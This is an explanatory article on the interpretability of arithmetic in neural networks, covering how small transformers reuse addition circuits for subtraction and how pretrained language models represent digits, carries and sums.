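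Longer numbers make the difference smaller still. An 11-digit answer needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, but ordinary 32-bit numbers provide about seven, so the hand-built network uses double precision. The author doubts that training could find this solution, because hardly anyone trains in double precision and the very large output scores would probably make training unstable. Three labels per digit pair don't need such precision, so a trained network is more likely to learn them.

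## How addition circuits are reused for subtraction

In 325-129, the tens digits are equal, so the tens place borrows from the hundreds only if the units place borrows from the tens. A network that writes its answer from the left has to work this out before it writes the hundreds digit. Subtraction therefore has the same kind of long-range dependency as addition, and a network that can add might handle it with parts it already has.

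Nearly all the evidence on how addition circuits are reused for subtraction comes from Quirke and colleagues, who trained 23 mixed models, which do both addition and subtraction, and some networks on subtraction alone. Qiu and colleagues left subtraction out of their study because they considered it similar to addition.

### Differences and borrows

The main parts of the addition method all have counterparts:

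- The digit difference is (D_n − D'_n) modulo 10. For 5 and 9 it is 6.
- The three-valued borrow is "borrow" if D_n is less than D'_n, "no borrow" if it is greater, and "undecided" if the two are equal.
- The resolved borrow is the true borrow out of a place once all lower places are taken into account.

TriAdd combines the labels as before, keeping the higher place's label unless it is undecided. A tie at the units counts as no borrow. Quirke and colleagues' formula omits this exception, but without it every place in 325-325 would stay undecided. Each answer digit is the digit difference minus the resolved borrow from the place below, modulo 10.

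Here is 325-129=+196, leaving out the extra leading zero that the fixed format adds:

| Place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 9 |
| Digit difference | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three-valued borrow | no borrow | undecided | borrow |
| Resolved borrow out of the place | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolved borrow from the place below | 1 | 1 | |
| Answer digit | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 always borrow, 45 never do, and 10 borrow only if the pair to their right does, the same split as for carries. *Rotation-Optimal Noncommutative Prefix Scans in Bit-Reversed Homomorphic Layouts* (2026), a paper on arithmetic with encrypted numbers, shows that borrows follow the same generate, propagate and kill rules as carries.

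The match is exact because we can turn subtraction into addition by replacing each digit of the second number with 9 minus that digit, adding the result to the first number, and adding 1. For 325-129 this gives 325+870+1=1196, and dropping the leading 1 leaves 196. A pair of digits that doesn't borrow because its first digit is larger becomes a pair that makes a carry, and a pair of equal digits becomes a pair that sums to 9.

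So a network could in principle subtract by relabelling the digits of the second number and running its addition circuit unchanged. But the heads that supply the base add are in the first layer and read only embeddings, and the embedding of D'_n is the same after a minus sign as after a plus sign. These heads therefore can't receive relabelled digits, so a network that reuses them for subtraction has to do so in another way.

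### When the answer is negative

The method above gives the wrong digits when the first number is smaller. For 325-329 it gives 996, because the units pair gives 6 and the borrow turns the zeros from 2-2 and 3-3 into 9s. The correct answer is -004, which requires subtracting the first number from the second.

Quirke and colleagues therefore treat subtraction with a negative answer as a separate class of question. It uses the reversed difference, (D'_n − D_n) modulo 10, and a borrow in the reversed direction. (Their appendix prints the ordinary difference here, which is a misprint.)

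| Place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 9 |
| Three-valued borrow | undecided | undecided | borrow |
| Resolved borrow out of the place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed difference | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reversed borrow from the place below | 0 | 0 | |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the resolved borrow out of the highest place is 1, the first number is smaller and the answer needs a minus sign. The reversed difference and reversed borrow then give the digits.

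The same three labels can be used for positive and negative answers. When the answer is negative, "borrow" and "no borrow" swap meanings and ties stay the same. The network has to keep "equal" separate from "greater" even at the units, where the distinction doesn't matter for positive answers. In 325-345=-020, the units digits are equal, so neither order of subtraction borrows from the tens. If the network resolved the units to "no borrow" and then swapped that to "borrow" because the answer is negative, it would give -010.

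### How the network finds the sign

The first token of the answer is its sign, which is always plus in addition problems. In subtraction, the network has to compare the two numbers by the time it reaches the equals sign. For 325-329, the sign depends on the units digits because the hundreds and tens digits are equal.

The mixed models can make the comparison in two ways, according to the 2025 version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues. One uses the three-valued borrows, and the other uses a separate "greater than" result for each digit pair. The same node usually computes both, and a model may use one for some digits and the other for the rest. Ablating the nodes involved flips the answer's sign.

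An accurate network can't be using the "greater than" rule as printed in that version. The rule compares the highest pair of digits and moves on to the next pair if D_n isn't the larger digit. For 290-310, it would move on to the tens because 2 is less than 3, then wrongly give a plus sign because 9 is greater than 1. The comparison should move on only after a tie, so the network needs to detect ties in any case.

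Some mixed models also depend on a node at position 0, which has access to only the first digit of the question. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network uses this digit to guess the sign of the answer. If the digit is 9, subtracting a random second number gives a positive answer about 95% of the time, and if it is 8, about 85%. They note that such guesses are sometimes wrong, which makes a very low loss harder to reach. The node may instead put the first digit, which is needed to compare the two numbers exactly, into a form that later layers can use.

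In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), language models trained on ordinary text often gave the right magnitude for a negative answer but left out the minus sign. In the small networks, a wrong sign should also make the digits wrong if the later digits depend on the sign already written. If so, changing the minus sign in -004 to a plus before the network writes the digits should produce 996.

### Copying an adder into a larger network

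Quirke and colleagues tested whether a network would build on existing addition circuits. They took an accurate addition model with two layers and three heads per layer, and copied the weights of its heads and MLPs into a new network, usually a larger one with three layers and four heads per layer. The copied weights went into the MLP and first three heads of each of the first two layers. The remaining weights started untrained.

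They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, with extra examples of rare cases for both. They did not protect the copied weights, so training could change or repurpose them.

Quirke and colleagues chose where to copy the weights partly to encourage reuse. They also considered the last two layers and the last three heads, but expected the network to be more likely to reuse addition circuits placed at the start. This makes sense, since later layers can use the output of earlier ones. Because of this placement, the experiment shows how much reuse can occur under favourable conditions.

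They also tried to preserve the addition circuits by restoring the copied weights every 100 training steps. They hoped this would make the finished network easier to interpret, because the part that adds would already be familiar. It hurt accuracy:

| What they restored | Layers and heads per layer | Addition failures per million | Subtraction failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (six runs) | 2–3 layers, 3–4 heads | 0–3 | 0–5 |
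| Attention heads | 4 layers, 4 heads | 3 | 8 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 layers, 3 heads | 17 | 3,120 |

All these networks handle six-digit numbers. Restoring only the heads did little harm, and the increase from 5 failures to 8 could be ordinary variation between runs. Restoring the MLPs too was much worse. But that network also had only three heads per layer, so it had no spare head in the first two layers, and almost everything specific to subtraction had to happen in the last two. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the fixed MLPs or the missing fourth head did more damage.

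Periodically restoring the copied weights is also different from freezing them. Between restorations, they could change for 100 steps while the rest of the network adapted to those changes. They were then reset, about 400 times in a run of 40,000 steps. A network with frozen addition weights might learn subtraction more easily.

### Subtraction is harder to get exactly right

Quirke and colleagues aim for an accuracy above 99.999%, or fewer than 10 failures per million questions. A six-digit subtraction-only model meets this standard with no failures, but a ten-digit one falls far short. Four of the nine mixed models trained from scratch meet the standard on both addition and subtraction, as do nine of the 12 that began with copied addition weights and trained freely.

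The difference between the operations is clearest in two ten-digit networks, each with two layers and three heads per layer. The addition model made no errors in a million questions after 40,000 training steps, while the subtraction-only model made 6,672 after 75,000. The seeds differ and there is only one run of each, but such a large gap is unlikely to be chance. The subtraction network has to compare the two numbers before it writes anything, and then needs one of two possible differences for each digit.

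The mixed models made these numbers of errors per million questions:

| Digits per number | From scratch: addition | From scratch: subtraction | Copied weights: addition | Copied weights: subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0–3 | 0–5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 50 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 295 | 6 | 7 |
| 11 | 0 | 13 | 11,066 | 1,120 |
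| 12 | 2 | 10 | | |
| 13 | 399 | 4,164 | | |

On questions of up to 12 digits, the networks trained from scratch almost never get addition wrong, so their errors are mostly in subtraction. The training data include additional hard cases for both operations, so a shortage of hard subtraction questions is not an obvious explanation for these errors.

These results don't show that copying the adder makes the final network more accurate. The networks with copied weights have the better total, nine out of 12 compared with four out of nine, but half of those 12 handle only six digits, where the network trained from scratch also does well. At other lengths, the networks with copied weights made fewer subtraction errors for 7, 9 and 10 digits and more for 5, 8 and 11, though the five-digit one was also smaller than its counterpart. At 11 digits, the network with copied weights got about 1.1% of additions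 wrong, while the one trained from scratch made no addition errors.

### What happened to the copied parts

In one sample mixed model with 96 useful nodes, Quirke and colleagues counted 48 inserted nodes, meaning nodes that had also been useful in the original addition model. They ablated nodes and recorded which classes of question went wrong:

| Class of question | All 96 nodes | The 48 inserted nodes | The other 48 nodes |
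|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 (88%) | 19 (40%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 (83%) | 30 (63%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 (60%) | 24 (50%) |

The last column follows by subtraction. The model uses the inserted nodes more heavily than the others for every class, though only slightly more for negative answers. Of the 48 inserted nodes, 39 serve more than one class. Their counts for the three classes add up to 111, so at least 24 of them must serve all three classes.

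Six inserted nodes that mattered for addition in the original model no longer do, and 19 nodes that weren't useful in that model now help with addition. So the network changed its addition circuit as it learned subtraction.

The 48 inserted nodes are also not fully independent, because heads and MLPs have the same weights at every position. All 48 come from at most six heads and two MLPs. If training changes a head so that it can also supply digit differences, the change can appear at every answer position and count as several reused nodes. Some of the other 48 nodes may also use copied weights, at positions where the original model didn't need them.

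### One head, three results

At the later positions, the same heads supply the base add, the digit difference and the reversed difference. For the digits 2 and 9, these are 1, 3 and 7. Quirke and colleagues think the heads learned the extra tasks easily because all three tasks map 100 possible digit pairs to ten possible results.

They also point out that such a head has no built-in way to determine which operation the question requires. They hypothesize that it writes all three results into the residual stream and a later stage selects one.

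The head may not need to compute any of the three results. If it writes a vector that identifies the ordered pair "2, then 9", the MLP can compute 1, 3 or 7 from it. Ablating the head would then damage all three classes, just as it would if the head computed each result separately.

But for subtraction, the vector must preserve the order of the digits, which addition doesn't require. A head that weights both digits equally writes the same vector for 2 − 9 and 9 − 2. Unequal weights would preserve the order.

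Two heads could also share the work, with one attending more to the first number and the other to the second. In a published map of one mixed model, two heads share these tasks at most answer positions. If the original addition heads weighted the digits equally, the model would have to change those weights during subtraction training or get the digits' order from another head. Comparing the attention weights before and after the transfer would show which happened.

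### How a later stage selects the result

The operator in the question and the sign at the start of the answer determine which result is correct. If the operator is plus, the correct result is the sum. If it is minus, the correct result is the difference when the answer starts with a plus sign and the reversed difference when it starts with a minus sign. At each answer position, at least one head typically attends to both tokens, and Quirke and colleagues think the MLPs use that head's output to keep one result and discard the other two.

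In the published map, the fourth head in the first layer does most of this, attending to both tokens at every position from 15 to 20. If this network began with weights copied from an addition model, the fourth head is the only one in that layer without them. That would make it a natural place for the selector, since an addition model doesn't need one.

Quirke and colleagues used patching to test whether the network selects a result this way, since attention to the operator and the sign doesn't prove that it does. During subtraction questions, they replaced the full selector state, the internal vector that carries information about the operation, with the state for addition. The network then produced the addition digit 96% of the time. For a units pair of 2 and 9, that means writing 1 instead of 3 or 7.

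This is good causal evidence that the network still has the information it needs for addition when answering a subtraction question. The evidence is strongest if the patched state comes from a question with different digits. If the digits are the same, the copied vector could contain the finished sum, and the network would only have to read it out.

No single direction in the selector state has the same effect, so a researcher cannot switch the selector from "subtract" to "add" by changing one quantity. Separating three classes can require two directions, the MLP may respond only to particular combinations of operator and sign, and the state may represent the operation differently at different positions.

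### Separate directions for carries and borrows

The network also has to adjust each digit for a carry or a borrow. Quirke and colleagues compared the directions in which the internal vectors change for a carry, for a borrow when the answer is positive, and for a borrow when the answer is negative. Both kinds of borrow change the vectors in the same direction, which is nearly at right angles to the direction for a carry.

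The shared borrow direction is more informative than the separation between carry and borrow. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so that separation needs no special explanation. Two borrow signals that had developed independently would probably be nearly orthogonal too. Their alignment suggests that the network uses the same signal for "subtract 1 from this digit", whichever number it is subtracting from the other.

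The same nodes may handle carries and borrows, but they represent the two differently. The carry and borrow signals are nearly orthogonal, at least where Quirke and colleagues measured them. This counts against two possibilities in which the signals would lie along the same line. In the first, the network represents a borrow as the opposite of a carry, because one lowers a digit by 1 and the other raises it by 1, so the signals point in opposite directions. In the second, the network subtracts by way of the disguised addition described above, and "no borrow" takes the place of "carry".

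### Borrow heads missing from the map

If a map of the circuit is complete, the network should still work when researchers disable everything outside it. When Quirke and colleagues did this for six-digit subtraction, accuracy fell to between about 0.37 and 0.5. It recovered when they restored roughly ten attention heads that help deliver the borrow. The original map had left these heads out as unnecessary.

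Quirke and colleagues' map missed some nodes because their search ablated one node at a time. Suppose two heads each write a borrow signal of strength 1, and the MLP lowers the digit whenever the total is above 0.5. Ablating either head alone leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays correct and the search marks both heads as unnecessary. Ablating them together leaves a total of 0, and the MLP no longer applies the borrow.

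| Heads left in place | Borrow signal | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | correct |
| Either one | 1 | correct |
| Neither | 0 | too high by 1 |

With ten heads, there are 45 pairs to test and 1,023 possible groups. Each additional head doubles the number of groups, so testing them all eventually becomes impractical. Starting with the reduced network and restoring heads until it works again takes far fewer tests, though it may also restore heads that aren't needed.

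The reduced network kept some of its borrow information. Only about 5.5% of random six-digit subtractions need no borrow, so a network with no borrow information would get that share of whole answers right. Losing the borrow into one place would make roughly half the answers wrong. If the reported accuracy is for whole answers to random questions, losing the heads reduced accuracy as much as losing the borrow into one or two of the five places that can receive one.

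This also affects the reuse counts for the sample model. If those counts come from ablating one node at a time, they leave out any node that has a backup. A node recorded as serving only addition may also help deliver borrows, and the true amount of sharing would then be higher than the table shows.

### What "reuse" means here

Some of the reuse is almost unavoidable, because addition and subtraction both need D_n and D'_n at the same position, and a head that brings them together for one operation can do the same for the other. Networks trained from scratch on both operations also have nodes that serve several classes of question, so shared nodes in a network with copied weights do not by themselves show that the copying caused the sharing.

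There is one fairly close comparison among the networks of Quirke and colleagues. Two six-digit mixed models have the same size, seed and number of training steps, but only one started with copied addition weights:

| Start | Addition failures per million | Subtraction failures per million | Heads in use, counted by position | MLPs in use, counted by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 0 | 54 | 26 |
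| Copied addition weights | 0 | 0 | 72 | 26 |

The two networks are about equally accurate, but the one that started with an adder's weights uses 18 more heads. That network is probably the sample model with the 48 inserted nodes, because one map of that model also shows 98 useful nodes. Counting the nodes that serve two or three classes in the network trained from scratch would give a baseline for the 39 out of 48.

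The attention heads are the clearest case of reuse. They still read the same digit pairs, but now supply information for three kinds of result. Carries and borrows are a weaker case, because they have separate directions even where they pass through the same nodes. The reuse counts, the selector patching and the comparison of directions each rest on only one network with one seed, whereas the failure rates cover more than 20 networks.

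The 2024 version of the paper aimed to let researchers verify an addition circuit once and insert it into a larger network, so that they would have less left to check. The results support a weaker form of this idea, in which researchers can use their knowledge of the addition circuit to decide where to look for digit differences and borrows. Verifying the original circuit doesn't by itself verify the inserted copy, because training changed the copied weights and six of the inserted nodes stopped contributing to addition. The attempt to keep both heads and MLPs unchanged led to thousands of subtraction errors per million.

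## Whether larger and differently trained models contain the same parts

Unlike the small adders, a pretrained language model learns to predict general text, and sums are only a small part of that text, so it could use a different method to add. Researchers have looked for the small networks' parts in models from 2021 to 2024, most with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

### Staircases in three language models

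In an early attempt in January 2024, Kruthoff gave 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers to three models with 7 billion parameters each: Alpaca, Zephyr and Llemma, the last of which had extra training on mathematics. These models read and write numbers one digit at a time, so their heads can line up digits by position. He picked the eight heads that most often showed staircase patterns while each model wrote its answers, then ablated them in pairs until he found a pair that mattered.

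| Model | Accuracy | Heads with at least a partial staircase | Accuracy without the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.33 | 164 | 0.17 |
| Llemma | 0.87 | 190 | 0.30 |
| Zephyr | 0.85 | 239 | 0.34 or 0.35, for two different pairs |

The models still produced answers in the same form after the ablation, so they had not broken down generally. In Alpaca, one of the two heads moves information from the first number to the second, and the other moves it from the second number to the answer, much as in Kruthoff's small decoders. In Llemma, both heads do both jobs.

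Kruthoff calls this evidence only suggestive. A large model has so many ways to move information between tokens that he expected to find at most part of the method. Besides the staircases, Llemma resembles the small networks in that its internal vectors separate by whether a digit pair sums to 10 or more and, in some later layers, by whether a carried one must be added to the digit.

The ablations don't show that Llemma uses these distinctions. They give only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model lost the base add, the carry or both. Any method that works on digit pairs would lose accuracy if the model could no longer bring the digits together. Kruthoff also chose the ablated pairs for their effect and reports no comparison with heads that lack a staircase.

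### When a whole number is one token

Llama 3 reads every number up to 999 as a single token, so 347+231 has only two number tokens to collect and no staircase can form. The model has to get the digits out of the vector for 347, because the digits have no tokens of their own.

The output changes even more, because the model has to produce the token 578 in one pass and so needs all three digits and any carries between them at once. A model that writes single digits needs only the 5 at first and can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes.

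### Neurons for each place

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate circuits for each place in two Llama 3 models and in OLMo 2 7B, which also has multi-digit tokens. They generated 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and recorded the activation of each MLP neuron. For each neuron and each place, they then computed a Fisher score:

F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

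Here c runs over the digit pairs that occur at that place, and n_c is the number of questions with pair c. The neuron's activation has mean μ_c and variance σ_c² on those questions, and mean μ overall. A neuron scores high for the units if its activation is similar on 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, which all have 7 and 1 in the units, and different on questions with other units pairs.

Fifty-five pairs of units digits add without a carry. With 1,000 questions, a neuron unrelated to the units would therefore score about 0.06 by chance, well below the cut-offs of 0.4 to 1.0 that Baeumel and colleagues tried. Even so, about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of the smaller Llama model belong to the group for at least one digit place, although the groups for different places overlap little.

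To test whether these neurons also help to add the digits, Baeumel and colleagues swapped activations between questions. For example, they ran the model on 123+456=579 but gave the units neurons the activations they have on 123+562=685. If these neurons control only the units digit, the answer should change to 575. The table shows how often the answer changed as predicted in 200 such pairs of additions, using the best cut-off for each group:

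| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

With hundreds of possible answers, these rates are good evidence that each group affects its own digit place. But the separation is imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised that of the predicted answer by 31. Another 18 points went to answers that took other digits from the second question. The remaining 30 points must have gone to numbers that are not a mixture of the two answers.

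Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers as single digits. Just before it writes the hundreds digit, 70–90% of the neurons in its later layers respond to the hundreds pair. Neurons that respond to the tens pair are common in only four layers, and no neurons pass the cut-off for the units pair. Baeumel and colleagues think the model computes the digit it needs next and uses the tens pair to check for a carry.

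A model that checked for carries only one place down would fail when the digits in that place sum to 9 and receive a carry from the place below. The experiment can't show whether Gemma has this weakness. In a sum without carries, the units are relevant to the hundreds digit only when the tens digits sum to 9, which is true of 10 of the 55 possible pairs. If a model used the units only in those cases, every units neuron could get a low score.

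### Whether the carry follows the swap

To test whether the units neurons also transfer the carry, Baeumel and colleagues started with 347+231=578 and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from 347+415=762, where 7 and 5 make a carry. The answer would be 582 if the carry came along with the units digit, and 572 if it didn't. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the answer without the carry rose far more. Swapping the tens neurons also favoured the answer without the carry, such as 528 over 628 when the activations came from 347+482=829.

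They conclude that the model probably handles carries by a separate mechanism. That would match the small networks, where the base add and the carry depend on different parts. However, their search used only questions without carries. A neuron that becomes active only when the units digits sum to 10 or more would have been inactive on all 1,000 questions, so the search could not have put it in the units group. The carry may come from neurons that read the same two digits in the same layers. Repeating the search on questions with carries would help find them.

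Probes find carry information in a pretrained model. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes for carries at the units, tens and hundreds began to improve around layer 14 and were almost always right by layer 19. Probes for the whole sum also came close to 100% accuracy at layer 19. But a probe can find a carry that the model hasn't computed. If the vector encodes the values of two digits linearly, even a linear probe can add them and check whether the total reaches 10.

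### Addition and subtraction neurons

In the small mixed model that began with copied addition weights, most of the inserted nodes served both addition and subtraction. Baeumel and colleagues report much less sharing in Llama 3 8B. They compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each operation in each of ten layers. On average, the two lists shared 19% of their neurons for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds.

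These figures are low, but chance would give only about 0.7%, since each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons. They also vary widely. For the hundreds, the overlap is 45% in layer 20 and zero in layer 24.

The figures for the tens are probably too low. In layer 15, the two lists share two neurons whether they cover the top 50 or the top 1,000. Two full lists of 1,000 would share about 70 neurons by chance, so at least one list must have fewer than 1,000, perhaps because it excludes neurons below a cut-off. The tens show this pattern in six of the ten layers. If a list contains only 40 neurons, dividing the overlap by 100 understates it.

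The comparison with the small networks is also loose, because two operations can share a node while using different neurons inside it.

### Adding without columns

Other studies describe methods that don't need a carry. Baeumel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, has one pathway that estimates the sum and another that computes the last digit. For 47+38, the second pathway would give a 5. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer, 85 is the closest number to it that ends in 5. The model therefore gets the tens digit right without recording that 7 and 8 make a carry.

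Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something similar in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used numbers from 0 to 99, each a single token, and modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each T gives a circle, and counting up by T goes around it once. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle for T = 10, each step is 36°, so 47 and 38 lie at 252° and 288°. These add up to 540°, which is 180° past a full turn, the position of 5. On the circle for T = 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 306°, the position of 85.

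The smaller circle gives only the base add of the units, as in modular addition, but the larger circle represents the size of the number, including the carry. The answer is still correct with an error of up to 18° on the larger circle, as long as the smaller circle gives the right last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description in GPT-J by patching in their fitted helix in place of the vector for one number. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs do this. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models with single-digit tokens must use additional algorithms to put the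 digits together.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* locates an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, with groups of neurons that compute the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 in parallel. The model uses the same module to work out which month comes six months after August. The researchers had to enlarge the circles in the model's activations to many times their natural size to show that the module affects the answer. They call their account incomplete.

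These findings can be partly reconciled with separate circuits for each place. A neuron that responds to the sum modulo 10 depends only on the units digits, so Baeumel and colleagues' search would place it in the units group. Among the high-scoring neurons they examined, one in the units group responds to even results and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described such neurons as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules without an overall algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that these rules may be fragments of the circuits for each place.

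The two accounts predict different answers for some swaps. For example, researchers could run the model on 340+231=571 and swap in the units neurons' activations from 340+418=758. If the model handles each place separately, the answer should be 578. If it combines a last digit with a rough size, the answer should be 568, the number ending in 8 closest to 571. Answers like 568 could account for some of the 30 percentage points that went to unexpected numbers. The published results don't list those numbers, but they would be easy to record in the experiment.

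### A carry with many values

Multiplication needs more from the carry than addition does. Let S_n be the sum of all the digit products that belong to place n, and c_n the carry that arrives there. The answer digit is again the last digit of S_n + c_n, and the outgoing carry is

c_(n+1) = (S_n + c_n) / 10, rounded down

The incoming carry is at most 1 in addition, but it can be as high as 30 in the products of four-digit numbers in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. If S_n is 100, the outgoing carry can be anything from 10 to 13, so the labels "carry", "no carry" and "undecided" are not enough.

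The small transformer in this October 2026 study reached 89% accuracy with spaces between the digits (the best of three runs) and 1% without them (a single run). The spaces may help because each one adds a position that only has to predict the next digit, but the study did not test this against other explanations, such as the model having more positions in which to compute.

The model uses the carry information at these spaces. When the researchers copied the vector at the space before the thousands digit from a question with an incoming carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10, the model's thousands digit changed to fit a carry of 5 in 84% of cases. They copied the vector after the fifth of six layers, so the last layer could still have drawn on other positions. Both questions had the same S_n, so the vector may hold either the carry alone or the sum of the carry and S_n.

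The study suggests that pretrained models rely on heuristics because their training never included a separate position for the carry. That may be part of the reason, but such a position can't be a general requirement for learning to carry, because the small adders of Quirke and colleagues learned to resolve carries through several nines with no spaces between the digits.
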